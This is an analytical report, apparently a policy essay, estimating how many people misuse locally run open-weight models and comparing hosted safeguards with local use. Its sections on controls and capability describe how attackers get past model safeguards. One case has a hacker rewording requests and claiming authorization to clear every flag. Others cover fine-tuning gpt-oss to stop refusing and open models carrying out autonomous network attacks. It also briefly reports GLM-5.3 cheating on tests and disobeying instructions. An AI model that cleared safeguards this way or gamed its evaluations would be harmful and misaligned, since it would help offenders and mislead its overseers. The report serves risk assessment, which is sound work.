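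Glazzard and colleagues argue from history that experts have often worried about the wrong tools. While governments were warning about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction or devastating cyberattacks, attackers were using knives and vehicles. They say that no one can yet confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization. They expect generative AI to make propaganda and research more efficient, but see little evidence that it gives terrorists new abilities.

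CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and popular platforms, with effects that build up gradually. Broekaert and Clarke find that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens likelier ones, such as propaganda and planning. Even so, they find that small gains can add up to large effects. Heath sees a more immediate danger. He cites research that describes AI as a force multiplier for terrorist groups, and findings that Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted its use for propaganda and attack planning.

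Terrorists who prefer simple tools may still use local models, because a stripped model now has many of the qualities on those lists. It is free to download, runs on most gaming computers, installs with a program like Ollama and works for many purposes. It is also much harder to detect than a hosted chatbot. Its main weakness is reliability, especially if the model is small.

ChatGPT has most of the same qualities and is already on many people's phones, which weakens this argument. It can translate a speech or answer general questions without the user giving a reason. A local model is the better choice only for an offender who fears surveillance or keeps getting refusals. The number of offenders who switch to one therefore depends on how many care enough about either problem.

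*ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* (Kozlowskyj, 2025) reports that Islamic State increasingly relies on generative AI but worries about anonymity. Glazzard and colleagues suggest that such worries may be one reason terrorists have used AI so little. If they are right, local models could lead some terrorists to start using AI and others to switch from hosted services. But Glazzard and colleagues also suggest that AI may solve few of the problems terrorists actually have and that supporters may not accept machine-made religious material as authentic, and a local model wouldn't help with either.

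Organizations that already train members to avoid surveillance are the most likely to adopt local models. People who act alone and on impulse are less likely to, since many of them type incriminating questions into an account in their own name. But future offenders may learn from news reports about suspects' ChatGPT histories that hosted chatbots keep records.

The obstacle to cybercriminals using local models is mostly quality, and it is shrinking. The forum complaints about slow, weak offline models date from 2025 or earlier. By August 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B, which fits on one high-end gaming card, scored far higher on general tests than the models those people had tried running at home. Hosted models have improved too, and the forum members who moved to Claude in 2026 seem to have wanted the best model they could get. Local models will probably appeal first to fraudsters who need a lot of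 passable text, because those fraudsters gain the least from using the best model.

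## Estimating how many people misuse local models

The number of misusers is the number of local users (the best guess is about 7 million a year) multiplied by the share who misuse their models. The closest available evidence for that share is the misuse rate on hosted services, which has to be adjusted for how local users differ.

### Misuse rates on hosted services

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that 245 million people use Claude in a month, according to The American Bazaar. The number of banned accounts is 4.7% of the number of monthly users, which is far too high to be a misuse rate.

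The main problem is that most of the rules people can break have little to do with crime. Anthropic bans accounts for violating its usage policy, consumer terms, commercial terms or list of supported countries. A student who uses Claude only for homework can lose their account for connecting from an unsupported country. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it bans for each reason.

The number of bans also changes too fast to reflect how many users mean harm. Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025.

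| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Claude gained users in that time, but stricter enforcement and people who open accounts in bulk probably explain much of the increase. One person with the right software can open thousands of accounts, and each banned account counts separately toward the total.

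The appeals give some idea of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. It overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or 0.4% of the total. If people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans (11%) would have been wrong. The true share is probably between 0.4% and 11%, because a spammer has less reason to appeal than someone who did nothing wrong. Even removing 11% of the bans would change the estimate little compared with the uncertainty about what the other bans were for.

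Rule-breaking looks similar when measured by revenue. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic told investors that customers who broke its rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A few large customers could account for most of that revenue, so the figure doesn't show what share of customers broke the rules. The filing doesn't identify these customers, and some may be companies that train their own models on Claude's answers, which breaks the rules but has little to do with fraud or violence.

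### How much of it is serious

A better starting point is the number of accounts that a company has linked to a particular crime. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts for all reasons in 2025, so these 832 amount to roughly one ban in 2,600.

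The 832 accounts are a minimum, because Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, left out accounts when they didn't know enough about the owner's methods. They don't say how many they left out. But some of the 832 posed little danger. The researchers scored each account's risk based on who the user seemed to be, how much Claude contributed and how much damage might follow. About two-thirds scored as low risk in the first half of the study and 44% in the second, though the researchers note that better detection may explain part of the change.

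Reports of child sexual abuse material are more common. American companies send them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026. Sensor Tower estimates that OpenAI has 1.1 billion monthly users, which gives about 115 reports per million. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the same period, or about 62 per million.

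These figures count reports rather than offenders. OpenAI says it may submit several reports about the same user or image, and it counts follow-up reports too. Most of Anthropic's reports (12,614) came from matching uploaded files against a database of known abuse images. That method can't detect someone who asks for an illegal story or writes messages to groom a child.

Changes in the number of reports over time are as hard to interpret as changes in the number of bans. Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives 947 reports from OpenAI in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Offending is unlikely to have risen 79-fold in a year, so wider detection, more users and more ways to upload files must account for much of the increase. Google also publishes its reports to NCMEC but, as Briefly notes, doesn't say how many involve AI, so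 they can't be used to calculate a rate for Gemini.

Two other sets of OpenAI data don't help estimate the misuse rate. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, but its analysis of individual users excludes banned users, so a misuse rate calculated from that sample would leave out known offenders. OpenAI also has to publish its moderation decisions in the European Union. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and that even a warning counts as a suspension. Dividing those actions by the number of European users would therefore give too high a rate.

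Companies also miss offenders whose requests look innocent. Anthropic warned investors that finding violations takes time and that some users come back with replacement accounts. Other offenders use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes data thieves who stole a password that lets software use a paid account from one of their victims, then used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A simple count of accounts would record the victim as the offender.

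This evidence leaves a wide range for the share of hosted users who commit or prepare serious harm in a year. OpenAI's child-safety reports come to about 0.02% of monthly users over a year. That figure overstates the number of people involved but covers only one kind of crime, so it is a reasonable low estimate. If a tenth of Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 were for serious misuse, and every account belonged to a different person, the rate would be about 0.5%, a reasonable high estimate. The calculations below use 0.1%, which is five times the low estimate and a fifth of the high one. Among a billion users, that would be a million people. The 0.1% is a judgement, and a company with full access to its own records could probably improve on it quickly.

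### Why local users may be different

The misuse rate among local users is the hosted rate multiplied by the selection factor, which is how many times as likely local users are to misuse a model as hosted users. The factor is needed because people don't choose at random how to run a model.

Refusals and bans raise the factor. Someone who wants a model to write blackmail messages has a reason, which ordinary users lack, to leave a service that refuses requests or monitors its users. Hughes and colleagues found signs that safeguards on the mainstream services hinder criminals, so some offenders must have this reason to leave.

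But a frustrated offender has other choices, such as buying a resold account. Beginners may not look for another model at all. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers valued the company of other hackers as much as the technical knowledge, so after a refusal from ChatGPT they may go back to the forum.

The hackers in Anthropic's data also had a good reason to stay with Claude. About 80% of the 832 accounts misused Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which needs a strong model to work well. But the tasks they used it for make switching to a local model more plausible. Two-thirds used Claude to develop malware, mostly before an attack began, and only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Someone writing malicious code in advance can check and repair a weaker model's work, which is much harder in the middle of a break-in.

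The honest majority of local users lowers the factor. Most local users seem to be software developers, and others are hobbyists or professionals with confidential documents. If these people are less likely than the average chatbot user to commit crimes, and few offenders use local models, the factor could be below one.

Bans can also push honest people towards local models. A programmer who loses an account for living in a country the provider doesn't serve may install Qwen at home and never do anything illegal with it. So even if someone collected evidence that bans push people towards local models, it wouldn't by itself show that the selection factor is high.

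Because so few people run models locally, the selection factor would change a lot if even a small share of offenders switched to local models. Suppose there are a billion model users, of whom 7 million run models locally and a million would misuse a model of some kind. If 2% of the offenders, or 20,000 people, switched to local models, they would join about 7,000 offenders who already ran them for ordinary reasons. The misuse rate among local users would then be about 0.39%, and the selection factor would be about 4. If 10% switched, the factor would be about 17. For the factor to reach 100, more than a third of all offenders would have to switch.

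### What share of all misusers are local

The selection factor and uptake together determine what share of all misusers are local users. Call uptake *a*, the selection factor *k* and the misuse rate on hosted services *m*. Out of *N* people who use models, *aN* are local users, and a share *km* of them are misusers. The other (1 − *a*)*N* people use only hosted services, and a share *m* of them are misusers. The local share of all misusers is therefore

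*akmN ÷ (akmN + (1 − a)mN) = ak ÷ (ak + 1 − a)*

Both *m* and *N* cancel out, so the share doesn't depend on the hosted misuse rate, which is hard to estimate.

The table applies the formula to three values of *k*, which are unmeasured assumptions chosen to show how the formula behaves. The 0.2% and 2% columns use the low and high ends of the earlier range for uptake.

| Selection factor (assumed) | Uptake 0.2% | Uptake 1% | Uptake 2% |
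|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 9% | 17% |
| 100 | 17% | 50% | 67% |

With uptake of 1%, local users would be about half of all misusers if each were a hundred times as likely as a hosted user to misuse a model. This is a demanding assumption, because it implies that 10% of local users misuse models if 0.1% of hosted users do, and that all local users do if the hosted rate is 1%.

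Readers who have a view about what share of misusers run models locally, but not about the selection factor *k*, can use the formula in reverse. With uptake at the best guess of 0.7%, the factor is about 1.4 if 1% of misusers are local, 7 or 8 if 5% are, about 16 if 10% are, and about 142 if half are. Hosted services clearly dominate the forum discussions and published cases. This makes a factor in the hundreds hard to defend, but it doesn't show whether the factor is closer to 2 or 20, because local misuse so rarely comes to light.

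The formula simplifies by putting each person in one of two groups, but most people who run a local model also use a hosted one. A developer who tests Llama at home and writes scam emails with ChatGPT is a local user and a misuser, but doesn't misuse a local model. The estimates below will be too high unless *k* counts only what people do with the local model.

### A head count from above

Starting with all local users and narrowing down to those who do harm gives the first estimate:

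*local misusers = model users × uptake × hosted misuse rate × selection factor*

The three cases below are based on a billion language model users. If 0.2%, 0.7% or 2% of them run models locally, there are 2 million, 7 million or 20 million local users.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local users in a year | 2 million | 7 million | 20 million |
| Misuse rate on hosted services | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
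| Selection factor (assumed) | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Misuse rate among local users | 0.02% | 0.5% | 10% |
| **People who misuse local models** | **400** | **35,000** | **2 million** |

The middle selection factor of 5 corresponds to 2% to 3% of all offenders switching to local models because they were hindered by hosted ones. It is deliberately modest because offenders, in their own discussions, show more interest in regaining access to hosted services than in leaving them.

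The low and high cases are further apart than the evidence requires, because each assumes that all three inputs are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they will usually partly cancel. Combining them on that assumption on a logarithmic scale, the usual method when numbers are multiplied together, gives a range of about 3,000 to 400,000 around the same middle value.

The errors probably aren't independent, but the most likely connection between them makes the extremes even less plausible. If local models became popular, most of the new users would be ordinary people, so the selection factor would fall as uptake rose. Twenty million local users with a factor of 20 is an unlikely combination, because it would require large numbers of both hobbyists and criminals to start running local models.

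### A head count from below

The second method starts with people who commit crimes and estimates how many of them use local models. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need a figure for uptake or for the misuse rate on hosted services. But it does need the number of offenders, and nobody has a reliable worldwide count of people who commit online fraud, write malware or plan attacks. The figures in the first row of this table are placeholders that a criminologist could replace.

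| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders whose crimes a language model could help with (assumed) | 500,000 | 2 million | 10 million |
| Share who use any language model for them (assumed) | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of those who use a local one (assumed) | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| **People who misuse local models** | **1,000** | **50,000** | **1.6 million** |

The middle value for the share of offenders who use any model is close to the 49% of American adults who use chatbots. The true share could be higher, since many offenders work at a computer all day, or lower, as the scarcity of talk about AI in the fraud communities on Dread suggests.

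The share of offenders who use a local model is the weakest input after the number of offenders. The known cases are consistent with a share of up to about half, depending on how strongly they are biased towards hosted services. At 50%, the middle estimate would be 500,000 people instead of 50,000. The middle value of 5% assumes that this bias exists, but that the forums give a roughly accurate picture because people discuss methods there whether or not they have been caught. It would be too low if careful professionals stay off the forums.

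The closeness of the two middle estimates, 35,000 and 50,000, is very little reason to trust them. Both methods put the number of people who misuse models of any kind at about a million, one by taking 0.1% of a billion users and the other by taking half of 2 million assumed offenders. Evidence from the same few forums also influenced the selection factor in one method and the local share in the other. Assuming 10 million offenders in the middle case would give 250,000 local misusers, and that assumption would be about as easy to defend.

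A fair central guess is that tens of thousands of people a year misuse local models in seriously harmful ways, though a few thousand and a few hundred thousand are both quite possible. The central guess would mean that roughly one local user in 200 does or prepares something seriously harmful with the model. Fewer would be active in a given week, but the drop is perhaps smaller than for local users in general, since a person who runs scams for a living has more reason to use the model every day than a hobbyist does.

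### Which numbers matter most

Changing one input at a time, with the others held at their middle values, shows where better data would help the estimate from above.

| Input | Range | Resulting number of local misusers |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted misuse rate | 0.02% to 0.5% | 7,000 to 175,000 |
| Selection factor | 1 to 20 | 7,000 to 140,000 |
| Local users | 2 million to 20 million | 10,000 to 100,000 |

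The estimated number of local misusers is most sensitive to the hosted misuse rate, though only slightly more than to the selection factor. The hosted rate doesn't affect the local share of all misusers, which depends most on the selection factor. Researchers have studied uptake most, but even a perfect count of local users would leave the number of misusers uncertain by a factor of several hundred if the other two inputs could still vary between their extremes.

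AI companies could reduce the uncertainty in the hosted rate without new research by dividing their bans by reason, estimating how many people were behind the accounts, and publishing the number of users over the same period. For now, Anthropic's ban total can be compared only with an outside firm's estimate of monthly users, which may miss people who use Claude only through programming tools. Detailed case reports can't replace these figures, because Anthropic says the operations it describes are the most notable and novel it has found and aren't typical.

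The selection factor is harder to estimate because no company can observe the people who run models themselves. Companies that host open-weight models could help a little by extending the monitoring that Tse and colleagues recommend to compare misuse on those models with misuse on closed ones. A higher rate on the open models would suggest that offenders seek them out for their weaker safeguards. The comparison wouldn't measure the additional effect of wanting to avoid monitoring, which is the strongest reason to run a model at home.

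Police records are probably the best untapped source. When investigators search a suspect's devices, they could note whether a program such as Ollama or LM Studio was installed and whether the suspect had used it for the crime. If they examined 300 fraudsters who had used a language model and found that 15 had used a local one, the true share among such fraudsters would probably be between 3% and 8%. The estimate from below has a twentyfold range, which this would narrow to less than threefold. Police catch careless offenders more often than careful ones, so the sample would still over-represent people who used ChatGPT under their own names.

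### Common errors in these estimates

Several mistakes are common in discussions of local misuse, and most lead people to overestimate how many people misuse local models. Comparing each mistake with the middle estimate of 35,000 people shows how large it is.

- Counting downloads as people. Sokhansanj's collection of safety-stripped models had 43.1 million downloads. If each were a separate local user and 0.5% of them were misusers, there would be about 215,000, six times the middle estimate.
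- Counting hosted open-weight use as local use. Mozilla estimates that open models handle about a third of all AI use. Treating that as a third of a billion people running models at home would give nearly 1.7 million misusers.
- Treating willingness as action. A stripped model's high rate of compliance is the chance that a harmful request succeeds, not the chance that anyone makes it. People's own willingness is a poor guide too, since most of the forum interest in criminal chatbots seems to have led to little.
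- Counting adult content as crime. Adult role-play made up perhaps 8% of the tokens that open-weight models handled on OpenRouter. Using that as the misuse rate among local users would give 560,000 offenders, most of whom had written a legal story.
- Counting every banned account as a criminal. If 4.7% of hosted users were misusers, as Anthropic's bans seem to imply, the same selection factor of 5 would make almost a quarter of local users criminals, or about 1.6 million people.
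- Treating an absence of cases as an absence of misuse. This is the one common error that makes the number too low.

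## How local use changes the risk compared with hosted services

A fraudster who writes scam messages with a model on a home computer does much the same harm as one who writes them with ChatGPT, but OpenAI can interfere with the ChatGPT user. The added risk from local use therefore depends on how well companies like OpenAI interfere with misuse, and on what people who misuse local models would do without them.

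### Controls that local users escape

People who run a model locally avoid the controls a hosted service can apply, which include filtering, monitoring, bans, repairs to safeguards and withdrawal of the model. These controls are far from perfect on hosted services, so losing them adds less risk than it would if they worked perfectly.

Hosted services rely on safety training and usually also run separate software that checks the text for dangerous content. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time. That is about 7% per attempt if every attempt has the same chance. The estimate is based on developers' tests of models released up to July 2025, and the success rate was slowly falling. A patient offender will often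 get through, but failed attempts take time and give the company a chance to notice. Someone running a model at home can leave out the checking software and choose a model whose safety training has been removed.

Safeguards also vary widely between developers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August 2026. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers published this for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. The result covers only simple techniques, so it doesn't show that Claude's safeguards always hold.

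Monitoring often fails because criminal work can look legitimate. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Security researchers obtained files from a computer the hacker used for the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker got around every flag by rewording the request and stressing that the work was authorized. Uren concludes that nobody can tell criminal hacking from authorized security testing without knowing more about the user.

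OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An offender can't get around registration by rewording a prompt, but could steal a registered customer's password. Nobody can impose such a check on a model that anyone can download.

Companies that host open-weight models could also monitor their customers, but they may not do it well. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 through hosted services to build working attacks on the Firefox browser. They described the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped them. In practice, an offender who moved from one of these services to a rented server would escape very little control beyond the provider's record-keeping,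 which might help the police later.

Bans mainly cost offenders time and money, as the forum trade in resold Claude accounts showed. A local user never has these costs.

A company that hosts its model can also correct a mistake for all users at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then returned to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. If testers found a similar problem in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a better version, but it couldn't delete the old one from anyone's computer.

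### How much harm a release adds

To assess marginal risk, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, compare open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. They propose six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the offenders are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
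4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six hadn't established an added risk, though this didn't make them wrong. For example, a researcher might show that an open model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus without checking whether Wikipedia does too.

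Using the same method, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake nude images of real people. They judged it low for software flaws because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake nudes because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models ran on an ordinary laptop, and defences were hard to find.

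Kapoor and colleagues' early 2024 judgement about software flaws needs revisiting. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. They knew of no evidence at the time that criminals had used open models to automate the search for software flaws, but those models were far weaker than GLM-5.3.

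As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people successfully misuse local models in a year. If 6,000 of them would have succeeded anyway with a hosted chatbot, a search engine or a ready-made script, open-weight models add 4,000 successful offenders. Nobody has measured the real ratio, but at this one the earlier middle estimate of 35,000 local misusers would shrink to 14,000.

The 6,000 can still matter. If local models let each of them do 50% more damage, the effect is the same as adding 3,000 typical offenders.

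The marginal risk also depends on how well hosted services block misuse. Suppose 5,000 of the 6,000 people who would have succeeded without open weights would have used a hosted chatbot, and better safeguards now stop half of those 5,000. Only 3,500 people would then have succeeded without open weights, so local models add 6,500 successful offenders. The marginal risk rises even though the local models haven't changed, because the alternatives are now less useful to offenders.

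Comparing each new model only with existing open-weight models can understate the risk. If forty releases each enable 100 more offenders, together they add 4,000, even though no single release seems important.

### Why the number of offenders can mislead

The number of offenders is a reasonable guide to the damage from spam and common fraud, because each person does a limited amount. If local users make up about 3% of all misusers, as the earlier middle estimates imply, they probably cause about 3% of this damage, unless they typically do much more of it than other misusers.

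A few capable people who might cause a rare disaster can add more to expected damage than thousands of other misusers combined. Suppose 35,000 local misusers each do $1,000 of damage a year, or $35 million in total. One skilled group with a 5% chance each year of carrying out an attack that costs $1 billion would add $50 million a year in expected damage. The group would barely change the number of offenders, and in 19 years out of 20 there would be no disaster to record.

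For this kind of harm, the number of capable offenders is more useful than the total number of offenders. If *n* people each have an independent chance *p* of success in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is *1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*. If each person has a 0.5% chance, the result is about 10% for 20 people and about 18% for 40. Adding a thousand incompetent offenders would barely change either figure.

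Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, argues that such safeguards depend on offenders having no access to the weights. Open-weight models lag by about four months on average, so they have since passed those 2025 models in general ability, though that doesn't prove they are as good at biology.

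How much any model would help an attacker is disputed. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the necessary information. They also suggest that finding it may not be the main obstacle. The 2026 essay cites later tests in which closed models outperformed virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Troubleshooting is closer to what an attacker would need, but answering questions about laboratory work is still much easier than doing it.

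### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The capability lag determines how soon offenders can run models at home that match today's best hosted ones. In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of the lag for hacking, comparing two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, and allowed five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, while eight would normally take more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

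AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack without help, using "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines and 32 steps from first entry to final goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

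AISI estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model even when it came out.

The open-weight models were much cheaper than Opus. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which may partly make up for V4-Pro's lower ability. These are hosted prices, and a local user would have to buy or rent hardware instead.

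AISI's tests covered only hacking. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the models, so the results overstate how well they would do against a well-protected company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also gives the network results less weight than the short-task results because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

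Closed models improved sharply in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. AISI warned that it couldn't use its estimate to predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, separately assessed GLM-5.2 and found that it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but well behind the strongest closed American models.

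Kimi K3 came next, in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone gives it a way in and tells it to attack.

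Kimi K3 was weaker at turning known flaws into working attacks. The agencies gave it 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with partial credit for intermediate steps. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker wants. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The agencies had switched off the closed models' safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers wouldn't get the same results. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

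Within weeks, GLM-5.3 had narrowed part of this gap. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Estimates of its lag depend on the test:

| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
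| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Anthropic, building working attacks | GLM-5.3 | Close to Mythos Preview | Just under 5 months |

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the source of the Epoch AI figure, places GLM-5.3 level with closed models that predate Mythos Preview. Abdullahi (2026) reports the Anthropic comparison in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. The lag there is shorter, at just under five months from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in early April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. This is unsurprising, because the comparison covers the skill that Z.ai seems to have trained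 most heavily.

A model can score well and still be unreliable. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that testers at the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks but disobey instructions in other tests.

The Firefox experiment better shows what GLM-5.3 can do to real software. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, it publishes the corrected code before most users receive the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the correction. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 do this for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

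A beginner might not have been able to do the same for $1,000. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate flaw that Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

An offender could probably run the same kind of attack in private. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.2, so at 4 bits it takes up about 160 GB and would fit easily on the rented eight-chip machine described earlier. Renting that machine for 48 hours, the limit Ament and colleagues set for each attack, would cost about $1,200, though a single machine might work more slowly than the hosted services did.

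Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two closed models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, they could do the same by the summer of 2027.

### OpenAI's tests of an altered model

Testing a model as its developer released it can understate the danger, because an attacker can train it further. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could keep training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions.

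The researchers trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without reducing its general ability. They also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using web searches and problems from experts, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed o3 model and several open-weight models.

The biology training partly worked. On OpenAI's four tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had judged that o3 couldn't give beginners meaningful help in making a known biological threat, so it drew the same conclusion about the altered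 gpt-oss.

The hacking training achieved very little. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and neither could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from giving up on promising approaches, misusing tools and wasting time on slow commands, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles.

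OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, partly because other open-weight models were already about as good on most of the biology tests. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this result. The researchers didn't give the rival models the same extra training as gpt-oss, which biased the comparison against gpt-oss. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and a determined attacker might do better.

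The conclusion about hacking doesn't hold for 2026 models. In 2025, even a specially trained gpt-oss couldn't get through an easy simulated network. A year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack without any special training. This fits the reason gpt-oss failed, since models have become much better at long tasks of every kind.

There is less evidence about biology. AISI's tests and the joint evaluation of Kimi K3 covered only hacking, so they can't show whether an altered 2026 model would give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might eventually become that capable. They also advised developers to consider the total risk as well as the marginal risk, because a series of small increases could add up to a dangerous level.

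### Defenders, offenders and displacement

Open weights help computer defenders as well as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach linked to OpenAI. The journalists Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have tools like these, which a few closed-model companies would otherwise control. Local models also offer privacy, and open weights let researchers examine a model closely and repeat each other's experiments.

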